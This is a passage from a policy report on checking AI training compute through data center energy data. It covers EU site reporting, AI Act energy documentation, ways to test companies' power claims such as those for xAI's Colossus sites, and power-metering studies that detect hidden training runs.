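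The secrecy hinders outside researchers more than it hinders an AI regulator within the Commission. With even one year of site figures, researchers could test estimates based on satellite images against measured consumption.

### How many sites reported

The average response rate was 36%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*, which describes the Commission's review of the scheme. No country could supply full information on how many data centers it had, so the percentage depends on estimates. It also counts sites rather than megawatts, so it doesn't show how much of Europe's computing capacity was missing.

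In the first reporting round, the regulation let operators omit total energy, IT energy and several other indicators if they could not measure them for technical reasons. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a review by the consultancy EY and two research organizations, therefore checked how many valid entries there were for each indicator. Its efficiency averages include only sites that reported both energy figures.

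The results also depend on what operators can count as renewable energy. The review found that renewable sources covered 87% of energy consumption, weighted by each site's use, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Operators can count certificates they buy from renewable generators elsewhere, so this doesn't mean 87% of the electricity reaching the sites was renewable.

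A low response rate matters less for AI oversight if the missing sites are small. A regulator could check whether they are by comparing the database with a list of large sites compiled from satellite images and permits, then ask the operators of any missing large sites to file.

### Efficiency labels from 2027

On September 21, 2026, the Commission put forward a second regulation, which would turn some of the reported figures into a public label grading each site's energy and water efficiency from A to G. The top energy grade would require a power usage effectiveness of 1.15 or less, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026).

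The European Parliament and the member states' governments had two months to object to the text but could not amend it. WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026) urged MEPs to object by November 9 because of the secrecy clause. On November 9, Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) still described the scheme as a proposal, with the first labels expected from August 15, 2027.

InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) points out that the scheme would not publish a site's total electricity use. Researchers might still be able to calculate it if they learn the site's water use from another source, because the water ratio is liters of water divided by kilowatt-hours of IT energy. For example, if a label gives a ratio of 0.3 and the local water company discloses that the site took in 150,000 cubic meters in the same year, the site's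 IT energy use was 500 million kilowatt-hours.

- **IT energy:** 150 million liters ÷ 0.3 = 500 million kWh, or 500 GWh
- **Facility energy:** 500 GWh × a power usage effectiveness of 1.2 = 600 GWh

If the label gave only the water grade, C, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 and the IT energy from 375 to 750 GWh. The method also fails at sites that use almost no water.

The new regulation would make some of the underlying data less useful for AI oversight. Operators would no longer report data traffic, which could have been a rough clue to whether a site was exchanging large amounts of data with other sites during training. They would also measure IT energy closer to the servers, at the rack according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), an analysis of the July draft. That should exclude more of the losses in power distribution but would make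 figures from before and after the change harder to compare.

Operators could voluntarily submit expected figures for sites that have not opened yet. According to Linklaters, a review due by the end of 2028 could lead to indicators of computing performance and some auditing of reported data. Sites that serve only defense and civil protection are exempt from reporting.

The Commission is also consulting until December 14, 2026, on minimum performance standards for efficiency and other sustainability criteria, and it plans to make a proposal in the second quarter of 2027. A very efficient site could meet these standards while training a model of any size.

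### The AI Act's energy figure

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, including the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If the provider doesn't know the consumption, the figure "may be based on information about computational resources used". The annex also lists the amount of computing used for training and the training time, but not the training site.

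The phrase "energy consumption of the model" appears in a list about how the provider developed the model, which suggests that it refers to training. On its own, the phrase could also include the electricity used to answer customers' requests. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance published in July 2025, includes a documentation form that has an entry specifically for training energy.

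On the form, developers give a measured or estimated amount in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, and describe the method. A developer that lacks the data for an estimate, perhaps because it rents its chips, can leave out the number and state what information is missing. For inference, developers report how much computing the model needs on a benchmark task, not how much energy it uses.

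The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request the figure, and so can national authorities. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to a separate set of documents, which need not include energy use. The Act gives the public no right to either set, and officials must protect any trade secrets they receive.

The duty covers models far below the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP of training compute as an indication that a model is general-purpose. At the efficiency of the 100 MW site with H100s, a run of that size uses about 113 MWh of IT energy. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

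Companies that declined to sign the Code still have to follow the Act. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither has committed to using the form.

Allowing estimates makes the duty practical, but it makes the energy figure a weaker check on the computing a developer reports. If a developer calculates energy from its own count of chip-hours or FLOP, halving that count would also halve the energy estimate, and the two numbers would still agree. Only a metered figure gives the AI Office independent evidence, so it needs the description of the method as much as the number. The Act allows the Commission to set a common method through a further regulation.

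### What developers have published

Some developers have published information about training energy voluntarily, but they have measured different things.

| Model | Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 1,287 MWh | Servers and facility overhead |
| BLOOM (BigScience, 2022) | 433 MWh | Chips at their rated power |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 30.84 million H100-hours, at 700 watts per chip | Chips; works out to about 21,600 MWh |
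| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 2.788 million H800-hours | Chip time, with no energy figure |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral, 2024) | 20,400 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent | Training and 18 months of use |

GPT-3 and BLOOM are almost the same size, yet the published energy figure for GPT-3 is three times as high. Part of the difference comes from BLOOM's newer chips, but the rest of the comparison is unreliable because the two calculations include different equipment. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson and colleagues, 2021) based GPT-3's figure on average server power and added 10% for the facility. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2022) multiplied chip-hours by the chip's rated 400 watts, which leaves out the rest of the server and the cooling.

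Meta's figures for Llama show how much a run's reported energy can depend on what is counted. The chips alone account for about 21.6 GWh at their rated power. Including the rest of the server and the network raises the power to 1.4 kW per chip and the total to 43 GWh. Adding 10% for cooling and other overhead brings the total to 47 GWh. A developer could report any of these as the run's energy consumption, and the highest is more than twice the lowest.

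Chip-hours are more useful to an analyst than megawatt-hours with no stated boundary, because the analyst can apply the same assumptions to every model. Analysts can also use them to check utilization. Meta reports that the Llama run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which, divided by the run's chip-hours, is about 35% of the chips' maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic. This matches the assumption used for the 100 MW site.

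Mistral's carbon figure can't be converted into training energy because it combines training with use and depends on the electricity mix. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and experiments. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI had already stopped disclosing hardware and training compute by 2023, when it left both out of its technical report on GPT-4.

### Comparing a site with a model

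The Commission can obtain both figures. The site regulation gives it access to every entry and doesn't restrict this to its energy department, although the text doesn't mention the AI Office. Suppose officials compare the two figures for the site in the water example, which used 600 GWh in 2026, including 500 GWh of IT energy. A developer says it trained a model there that year using 120 GWh, metered at the servers.

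| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could the site have supplied the run? | 120 ÷ 500 | Yes, with 24% of its IT energy |
| How much IT energy went to other work? | 500 − 120 | 380 GWh, enough for three more runs of that size |
| How much training could the site have done at most? | 500 GWh ÷ 113 GWh per 10²⁶ FLOP | About 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The last row assumes H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization, and newer chips would raise the limit. The calculation uses IT energy throughout because the developer metered its servers. Dividing the developer's 120 GWh by the site's 600 GWh would understate the run's share, because the site's figure also includes non-IT energy.

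The comparison can expose some claims that are too high, but not claims that are too low. A claim of 700 GWh of server energy would mean that the developer had used another site, trained across more than one year or made a mistake. But if a developer used 240 GWh and reported 120 GWh, the site's total would not change, and officials could easily attribute the missing 120 GWh to inference or experiments. Officials most need to catch understatement, because a developer trying to stay below a regulatory threshold has a reason to understate its training.

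Comparing the energy figure with the FLOP figure in the same documentation may reveal more. If the developer reported 120 GWh but only 10²⁵ FLOP, the reported energy would be more than ten times what H100s should need for that much computation. The AI Office would then have good reason to ask whether the FLOP figure was too low or the energy figure included experiments.

Officials could make fuller use of the site's total only if every user of the site reported its share, including energy used for inference, which neither law requires. Officials would also have to wait for the data. If a run lasted from November 2026 to February 2027, the site's figures covering January and February would not be due until May 2028.

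Location is an even larger obstacle, because the AI Act covers models on the European market wherever developers train them, while the EU database covers only sites in the EU. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, so for many frontier models the AI Office could obtain a training-energy figure but would have no site report to compare it with.

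## Checking the figures companies give about themselves

The American and European reporting schemes both depend on self-reported figures, which no outsider has measured. An accurate figure can still mislead, because "a gigawatt site" may refer to the power its owner has announced, ordered, installed or used. Owners also have reasons to overstate the number to investors and understate it to permit officials. Anyone checking a figure has to find out what it measures before testing whether it is true.

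### Five power figures for one site

Colossus 2 had at least four different power figures in spring 2026, none of which was its actual electricity use. The announcement in the table comes from a January 17 post by Elon Musk, reproduced in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a copy of a Tom's Hardware article. The other figures come from Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*.

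| Kind of figure | What it measures | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | What the owner says the site will have | 1.5 GW by April |
| Ordered | Equipment under contract | 1.9 GW of large gas turbines |
| Permitted | What officials have approved | About 1.2 GW of permanent generators |
| Installed | Equipment on the ground | About 1.3 GW of temporary turbines |
| Drawn | Electricity in use | No published figure |

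The permitted and installed figures are close only by coincidence. The permit covers 41 permanent generators, none of which xAI had installed by mid-May. The turbines on the site were trailer-mounted machines that the permit did not cover. An analyst who added the two figures would get about twice the site's installed power.

Journalists often confuse the power capacity installed at a site with the power it draws. TechSpot, for instance, wrote that Meta's Prometheus site "draws roughly 691 megawatts", but that number is Epoch AI's estimate of the site's capacity.

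Companies' own definitions also need checking. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, claims in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to have the first coherent "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. The filing's glossary applies that term to anything "designed to" generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt, so the claim could be true of a cluster that uses far less.

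SpaceX also gives Colossus 1 and 2 a combined "compute power" of about 1.0 GW, with more capacity available for data center operations. If this again means server power, other IT equipment and a facility overhead factor of 1.4 bring the total to about 1.6 GW. In that case, using 1.0 GW as the two sites' total demand would understate it by more than a third, and attributing the whole gigawatt to Colossus 2 would overstate that site's server power.

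Construction times depend on definitions too. SpaceX says it brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days, while Epoch AI's timeline has 233 days between land clearing and that cluster's opening. Both figures can be right if SpaceX starts counting at a later stage, such as the arrival of the first racks.

A company's yearly total shows neither its peak power use nor how much electricity each site used. Clean-energy certificates let a company report gas-fired electricity as renewable, which changes its reported emissions but not the megawatt-hours its chips use. Estimating how much computing a site does therefore requires its electricity consumption before the company subtracts certificates. The difference between consumption before and after certificates is growing, because most developers that build their own power plants choose gas while promoting renewables, according to E&E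 News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas*.

### Power that never passes the utility's meter

Behind-the-meter generation is the largest gap in utility data. Cleanview reports that Colossus 2 has no utility power, so the utility's records would show no electricity use for one of the world's largest AI sites.

Colossus 1 has 300 MW of grid power and 12 gas turbines with a combined capacity of about 198 MW. Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 340 MW, or about 476 MW for the whole facility, assuming an overhead factor of 1.4. The grid connection alone could not supply that much, but the turbines raise the total to about 498 MW. The site's batteries can deliver another 120 MW for short periods, but an analyst should leave them out of the total because they only store electricity from the grid and the turbines.

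In February 2026, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* identified 46 US data centers that planned to build their own power. Their combined capacity was 56 GW, roughly 30% of all planned US data center capacity, according to the American Public Power Association. That count is widely quoted, but a new edition by Cleanview's chief executive, Thomas, lists 59 sites and about 90 GW.

These totals mostly count planned capacity. Only about 2 GW was operating in mid-2026, at four projects, and xAI's two sites accounted for three-quarters of it. Another 1.2% of the 90 GW was under construction, 36% had permits, and the remaining 60% was only announced or in early planning. Thomas expects about 3 GW to be online by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later.

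The blind spot is therefore small today but includes very large sites. For example, Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Virginia entirely on eight of its own turbines since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. At about 16.5 MW each, the turbines could supply 132 MW, well above the 50 MW threshold for the American register of large loads, but the register could still miss the site. Air permits are a better source for such sites because they often list turbine models and capacities that press releases leave out.

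### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Reporting a larger power capacity helps a company that is raising money. Thomas estimates that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At that rate, an investor who believes a 350 MW site has 1,000 MW would overestimate its potential revenue by roughly $7 billion a year.

Developers at an earlier stage need to look credible to tenants and lenders. According to Cleanview, Fermi America's website describes its Project Matador as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months. The company could not raise the money to build because it had no tenant. Developers also pursue several projects while intending to build only one, and may file duplicate grid connection requests to hold a place in the queue.

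Reporting a smaller figure makes it easier for a company to get permits and deal with neighbors. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that its turbines needed no permit if they were mobile and ran for less than 12 months, according to Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026). Under that rule, an owner benefits from describing a long-term power supply as temporary. Owners also have a reason to predict a low peak when electricity rates charge for peak demand, and to report figures just below legal thresholds set in megawatts or FLOP.

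A company can face both pressures at once, so a checker should compare what the company tells different audiences. In May 2026, the civil rights group NAACP asked a court to shut down the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power Colossus 2. xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The statement helped xAI's case, but it also confirmed that turbines the company had described as temporary were essential to the site.

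### The turbine disputes in Memphis and Southaven

Thermal images of Colossus 1 provided the clearest contradiction of an official statement. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the turbines there and later represented the NAACP in court, obtained aerial photographs that revealed 35 of them in April 2025. Days after the group obtained the photographs, Memphis mayor Paul Young said that only 15 turbines were running. The group then commissioned thermal images, which showed more than 30 in operation, according to its article *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The Guardian counted 33 turbines giving off heat, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

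Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* reports that the group put the capacity of all 35 turbines at 422 MW. If each turbine had the average capacity, 15 could supply about 180 MW and 33 about 400 MW.

An estimate of the site's power demand would not have been enough to disprove the mayor's claim. Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100 and H200 chips by February 2025, which at 1.4 kW each would need 280 MW of IT power, or about 390 MW with overhead. Fifteen turbines and the 150 MW of grid power that xAI was receiving by May would supply 330 MW, which is too little for full load but enough for a site running at 80% of capacity. The thermal images disproved the claim by showing which turbines were hot, though they did not show how much electricity each was producing.

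xAI's defense was about the law. One of its consultants argued that temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*, which also used a thermal drone to check the later turbines at Southaven.

At Southaven, nobody could agree on how many turbines there were.

| Date in 2026 | Turbines | Who counted |
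|---|---|---|
| April 7 | At least 27 | NAACP, in its lawsuit |
| May | 33 | NAACP, in its request for an injunction |
| May | 46 | Mississippi's environmental regulator |
| Mid-May | About 59 | Cleanview, from satellite images |
| October | 69 | The lawsuit, as Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) describes it |

Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* reports that the regulator gave Mississippi Today its figure of 46 after the NAACP had gone to court with 33. The counts differ partly because xAI kept adding turbines. Counts from images also include turbines that aren't connected, so Cleanview's 59 does not prove that the regulator's 46 was wrong. Still, the highest count for May was almost twice the lowest. The Next Web blames the company for a similar gap in the headline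 of *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*.

The permit file did not resolve the question either. In its *Comment on Draft Clean Air Act Prevention of Significant Deterioration Construction Permit*, the NAACP objected that the draft permit for the permanent plant did not disclose 27 temporary turbines already on the site.

The regulator maintains that the temporary turbines comply with state rules. On October 30, 2026, federal judge Debra Brown ruled that they are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's clean-air plan and let the lawsuit proceed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She had not yet ruled on the request to stop the turbines. In August the company had said it would replace them with a permitted power plant, and Tom's Hardware expects the replacement to take at least a year (*SpaceX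 loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, 2026).

### Chip counts

Musk's claims about chip numbers have a mixed record. Epoch AI accepts that Colossus 1 had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s online in February 2025, roughly when Musk said it did. In January 2026, he posted that Colossus 2 was a working gigawatt cluster, and his company advertised it as having 550,000 chips. Epoch AI's timeline shows only the first cluster of 110,000 chips running then, and 440,000 chips by mid-June.

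Musk has since said that Colossus 2 would have "around 1.2M Blackwells" by the end of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. (Blackwell is the chip generation that includes the B200 and B300.) At the site's average of about 2.15 kW per chip, they would need 2.6 GW of IT power, far more than the 1.5 GW that Epoch AI forecasts for February 2027. But each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon, called dies. If Musk was counting dies, he meant 600,000 chips, which would need about 1.3 GW, a plausible figure. A regulator's form should therefore ask for the exact product name and the number of packaged chips, not dies.

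### How to check a declared figure

The following procedure compares a declared figure with the equipment that the site would need to support it.

1. **Define the claim.** Record the site, the date and the kind of power. Ask whether the figure includes cooling and other overhead.
2. **Add up the supply.** Take the utility's contracted or metered power and add the generators on the site. Use permits to identify models and images to confirm that the machines are there. Leave out batteries and spare generators.
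3. **Estimate the cooling.** Calculate how much IT power the visible cooling units could support.
4. **Count the chips.** Multiply deliveries by power per chip, including the chip's share of the server and network. Supplier invoices are better evidence than the owner's statements.
5. **Convert everything to IT power and find the lowest result.** A site cannot use more power than its weakest part allows.
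6. **Ask the owner to explain any large gap.** Outside estimates of power can be off by a factor of 1.4, so a difference of 10% or 20% proves little.

The procedure is much better at catching overstatement than understatement. A single missing component, such as cooling, disproves a claim that a site is running at a gigawatt. An owner who understates a site's power use can say the extra equipment is spare or idle, and then only a meter, fuel records or thermal images can show otherwise.

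### Colossus 2 in January and June 2026

The table shows the procedure applied to Colossus 2 at two dates. The inputs are published figures except for the overhead factor of 1.4, which is an assumption, so the results are an illustration, not a measurement.

| Check | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared power | 1,000 MW, in Musk's post | Over 830 MW for servers, in the S-1 |
| The same as IT power | 714 to 1,000 MW | About 946 MW |
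| Utility supply | None | None |
| On-site generators | 495 MW ÷ 1.4 = 354 MW | 1,300 MW ÷ 1.4 = 929 MW |
| Cooling | About 290 to 350 MW | About 850 MW |
| Chips | 110,000, or 239 MW | 440,000, or 946 MW |

Musk did not specify what his gigawatt included. The lower end of the January range assumes that he meant facility power, the reading most favorable to him. Even then, the site had only about half the generation and cooling that a gigawatt would have required. The estimate based on the chip count is lower still, at 239 MW. Musk may have been describing the cluster's design capacity, but he called the cluster "now operational".

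The June figures agree to within about 10%, so the company's declaration is credible. But at an overhead of 1.4, IT power of 946 MW would need about 1,320 MW of facility power. That is slightly more than all the turbines Cleanview counted in mid-May could produce, and operators normally keep some turbines in reserve for repairs. Either the site's overhead was lower than 1.4, or the site could not yet run every chip at full power. The turbines xAI added later would ease the shortage.

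The chip count in June is also a weak check, because both the number of chips and their power come from the company's filing. Only the generators and the cooling provide evidence from outside the company. A delivery record from Nvidia or the server manufacturer would provide more.

### An illustration using fuel records

Capacity checks don't test a claim about yearly energy use, but gas purchases can be used to test one if the site has its own turbines. In an invented example, an operator declares 500 GWh of facility energy for a year. The utility's meter recorded 350 GWh, and the gas supplier delivered fuel containing 600 GWh of heat.

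- **Electricity from gas:** 600 GWh × 35% turbine efficiency = 210 GWh
- **Total supply:** 350 + 210 = 560 GWh
- **Unexplained:** 560 − 500 = 60 GWh

Turbine efficiency is uncertain, but a range of 32% to 38% still gives a total of 542 to 578 GWh, so the gap is probably real. It could have an innocent cause, such as electricity that the site sold to the grid. If the missing 60 GWh, a gap of 12%, went into training on H100s, it could support about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train an unreported model at four times the European threshold for systemic risk.

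### Trusting the reports or measuring from outside

The best argument for trusting self-reports is that companies can face legal penalties for false ones. SpaceX's filing is far more precise than Musk's post and gives the number of processors and megawatts for each cluster. Securities law also leads companies to disclose facts they would rather not advertise. SpaceX warned investors that injunctions or revoked permits could harm its AI business, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*.

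But the possibility of a penalty does not mean that anyone has checked the megawatt figures. SpaceX had to state that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had not judged whether its document was accurate. The German regulator BaFin approved SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) only for completeness, comprehensibility and consistency. Liability for the prospectus summary depends partly on whether it misleads when read together with the rest of the document, so a generous definition in a glossary could help a company defend a figure that most readers would misunderstand.

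Energy audits could close much of this gap. A financial audit covers the accounts, not the description of the business where SpaceX gives its gigawatt figure. An energy auditor could go inside the site, read the meters and compare the readings with fuel bills and customers' contracts. That would reveal how much power the site drew and who used it, which satellite images can't show. But the audit may not be independent, because an operator that selects and pays the auditor may also limit what the audit covers.

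Self-reporting also takes little extra work, because operators already meter their equipment. Outside measurement requires sharp images, sometimes a drone flight, and an analyst's time for every site. Companies can also argue that detailed power figures reveal their expansion plans and chip purchases to competitors. In a reply quoted by TechSpot, Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain said that insiders already have "a lot of proprietary data" that most people lack. The case for keeping capacity secret is weak, because competitors can buy the same satellite images as researchers. The case is stronger for customers' names and hourly use, which a company could give to a regulator in confidence.

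The US government has made a similar argument on national-security grounds. In June 2026, the Justice Department joined the Southaven case on the company's side and called the data center "a matter of paramount national security". Judge Brown let the department intervene but refused to dismiss the case, Mississippi Today reports. Her ruling concerned who may enforce the Clean Air Act, so it does not settle how much a company could withhold from an AI regulator on security grounds.

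Supporters of outside measurement argue that nobody should have to rely on one kind of source. The Federation of American Scientists says permits and company publications "cannot be relied upon exclusively". Simple counts from images seem repeatable. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers at the site in August 2025, and Epoch AI counted 121 in September.

Turning those counts into megawatts is harder, and outsiders make mistakes too. Some of their estimates also depend on company figures. Epoch AI's estimate of 946 MW for Colossus 2, for example, starts from the company's own filing. News reports can introduce further errors. Epoch AI gave 15% as the share of the world's AI computing that its map covered, but TechSpot reported that the sites missing from the map held about 15%. TechSpot appears to have reversed the figure, since the missing share would be 85%.

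A regulator can use images and permits to confirm that a site exists and put an upper bound on its power use, without the owner's cooperation. The owner's records are the only practical source for actual use and each customer's share. An auditor appointed by the regulator needs to check those records, and both the generators and the grid connection need meters. An audit of only the utility's meter would miss all the power used at Colossus 2.

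## Metering a site to tell whether it is training

An inspector with a meter at an AI site can use the total energy consumed over a period to estimate the most computing the chips could have done. Moment-to-moment fluctuations in power draw are evidence of what kind of computing it was.

Power fluctuations look more useful than total energy so far. In simulations, a meter that takes two readings a second detected nearly all large training runs, while an operator could hide a great deal of computing if only total energy were measured. Researchers have not yet tested either method at a working AI data center.

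### The once-a-second beat

In each step of a training run, all the chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, which takes less power than computing. A large run repeats this cycle about once a second for weeks, so the site's power draw rises and falls at regular intervals.

Ko and Zhu (2025) modeled this pattern in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study whether AI sites could destabilize the grid. In their model, the beat repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times per second, or at 0.5 to 1.5 hertz (Hz). Computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by an average of 30% during the exchange. If the 100 MW site used all 77 MW of its IT power for one run, its IT load would drop to about 54 MW and recover roughly once a second.

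The model's numbers come from published measurements of chips and computing clusters, and from grid disturbance reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz. Ko and Zhu say they could not check the model against any of the newest data centers because measurements from those sites are not public.

Inference power has no comparable regular cycle. An inference server adds and removes customers' requests at every step, so its workload keeps changing, and separate servers don't wait for one another. When the power draw of 10,000 chips fluctuates independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the total swing is only about 100 times that of one chip, compared with 10,000 times if they all rose and fell together. Large swings in power can come from training or inference, as the IEA found, but a swing that repeats at a regular interval points to training.

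### Following a beat that drifts

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this beat. They had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated the power draw with Ko and Zhu's model of training and their own model of inference. In each simulation, one large job has 90% of the site's AI computing power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models to particular tasks, share the rest. The detector has to classify the large job as training or inference. They generated 200 five-minute recordings, or traces, for each type of large job in every setting they tested.

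The beat of a real training run drifts over time. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole run. Studies of large clusters found slowdowns of tens of percent that lasted from tens of seconds to hours. A 20% slowdown lowers a 1 Hz beat to 0.8 Hz.

To follow a moving beat, the researchers borrowed a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves:

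1. Cut the five-minute trace into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds. In each piece, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
2. Compare each frequency's strength with the median strength in the same piece. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the frequency's contrast, so a frequency ten times as strong as the median has a contrast of 2.3.
3. Choose one frequency in each piece to form a path through the trace. Subtract one point each time the path moves to a neighboring frequency, and two if it skips one. Find the path with the highest score.

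Score = (total contrast along the path − total frequency steps moved) ÷ number of pieces

Suppose a beat is ten times as strong as the median in all 36 pieces and moves by one frequency step nine times. Its score is (36 × 2.3 − 9) ÷ 36, or about 2.05. Inference also produces strong frequencies, but they jump at random, so a path that follows them loses most of its points. In one simulated inference trace, the best path scored 0.73.

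The detector raises an alarm when the score passes about 0.91. The researchers chose this threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 1% of traces without a large training run. That rate is approximate because it is based on only two false alarms among the 200 such traces in each setting.

| Typical drift of the beat | Runs the path method detected | Runs a single-peak test detected |
|---|---|---|
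| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |

The single-peak test looks for one strong frequency in the whole trace, so it fails once drift spreads the beat over several frequencies. A second fixed-frequency test detected at most 3% of runs at any drift. The path method still detected 99% of runs at a drift of 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz, which is far more than an ordinary slowdown would cause.

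### Watching for a whole day

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows. They compared each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated inference windows. If *p* is roughly the share of those windows that scored at least as high, then:

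Evidence = 1 ÷ (2 × √*p*)

The test multiplies the evidence from each window and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A typical inference window has a *p* of 0.5 and evidence of about 0.7, so it shrinks the product. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 comparison windows has evidence of about 35. Two in a row give a product of about 1,250, so a clear training run could trigger the alarm within ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms, close to the researchers' target of one in 1,000.

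The product keeps shrinking during a long quiet period, so an inspector would need to restart the test regularly. Restarting it daily across the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would produce about 36 false alarms a year at the target rate. That number is manageable if inspectors respond to each alarm with a question rather than an accusation.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator might try to hide a run, at 46 settings in all. The detector found at least 95% of the runs in 43 of those settings. The most effective attempt hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but the day-long test flagged 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Almost all of the remaining 13% would have gone undetected even with longer monitoring.

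In an experiment with a language model, an operator hiding a run this way needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. With that much extra compute, a run that would normally take 61 days at the 100 MW site would take about 118. Better tuning reduced the extra compute to 81%. The model had only 30 million parameters, so the figure for a frontier model could be quite different. An operator might also find a better method than the eight in the study.

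### What the meter has to record

The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

| Meter | Runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 readings a second, almost no averaging | Nearly 100% |
| 20 readings a second, each a half-second average | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each a one-second average | 32% |
| 1 reading a second, almost no averaging | 33% |

A one-second average hides a one-second beat because every reading covers a full cycle and comes out about the same. Taking one instantaneous reading a second also misses it, because each reading falls at about the same point in the cycle. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter does not filter out fast changes before recording them. Otherwise, it needs about 3.4 readings a second.

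Utility billing data are far too coarse to show whether a site is training. Utilities typically bill large customers from readings that each cover 15 minutes to an hour. A 15-minute reading combines about 900 beats into one number, while the slowest suitable meter would take 1,800 readings in the same time. Billing data can show that a large load started in March and stopped in May, but a busy inference service could produce the same pattern. Yearly surveys don't show when a load started or stopped.

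The meter does not need to be especially precise. The simulated meter had random errors of about 0.5% of the average reading, and the researchers calculated that only far larger errors would matter. Two readings a second produce 172,800 numbers a day, which any computer can store.

Deciding where to put the meter is harder. At a site with its own turbines, an inspector could meter every power source and add the readings, but the meters' clocks would have to agree to well within half a second. Metering the cable into each building avoids this problem. If a run covers several buildings, each cable should still show the beat, because all the chips work in step. The simulations also assume that the inspector owns the meter and that the operator cannot tamper with it, which an agreement would have to guarantee.

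A training run can be detectable even when the site is also doing unrelated work. In a further simulation, a run that made up half of a site's load still triggered three more elaborate detection rules. This matters for sites such as Colossus 2, where several companies share the chips.

### Measurements on single chips

Researchers have made real measurements on individual chips and small groups of them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their program sorted the traces into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 55% of the time.

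The clearest sign of training was the drop in power at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters. When training was disguised, the program still detected at least 99% of traces for three of the four methods tested. For the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and an added rule raised that to at least 98%.

The probe took about 10 million readings a second. Accuracy was still 95% at 38,000 readings a second, but that is 19,000 times the rate of the slowest meter that worked in the facility simulations. The 97% accuracy therefore can't be assumed to hold for a meter at a site's entrance.

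Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, sampled nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. One reading a second was enough because the program compared nine kinds of measurement and did not depend on the beat alone. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

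The operator's own software reads the built-in counters, so the operator could alter the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this. Using an inspector's probe avoids the problem but requires access to the equipment.

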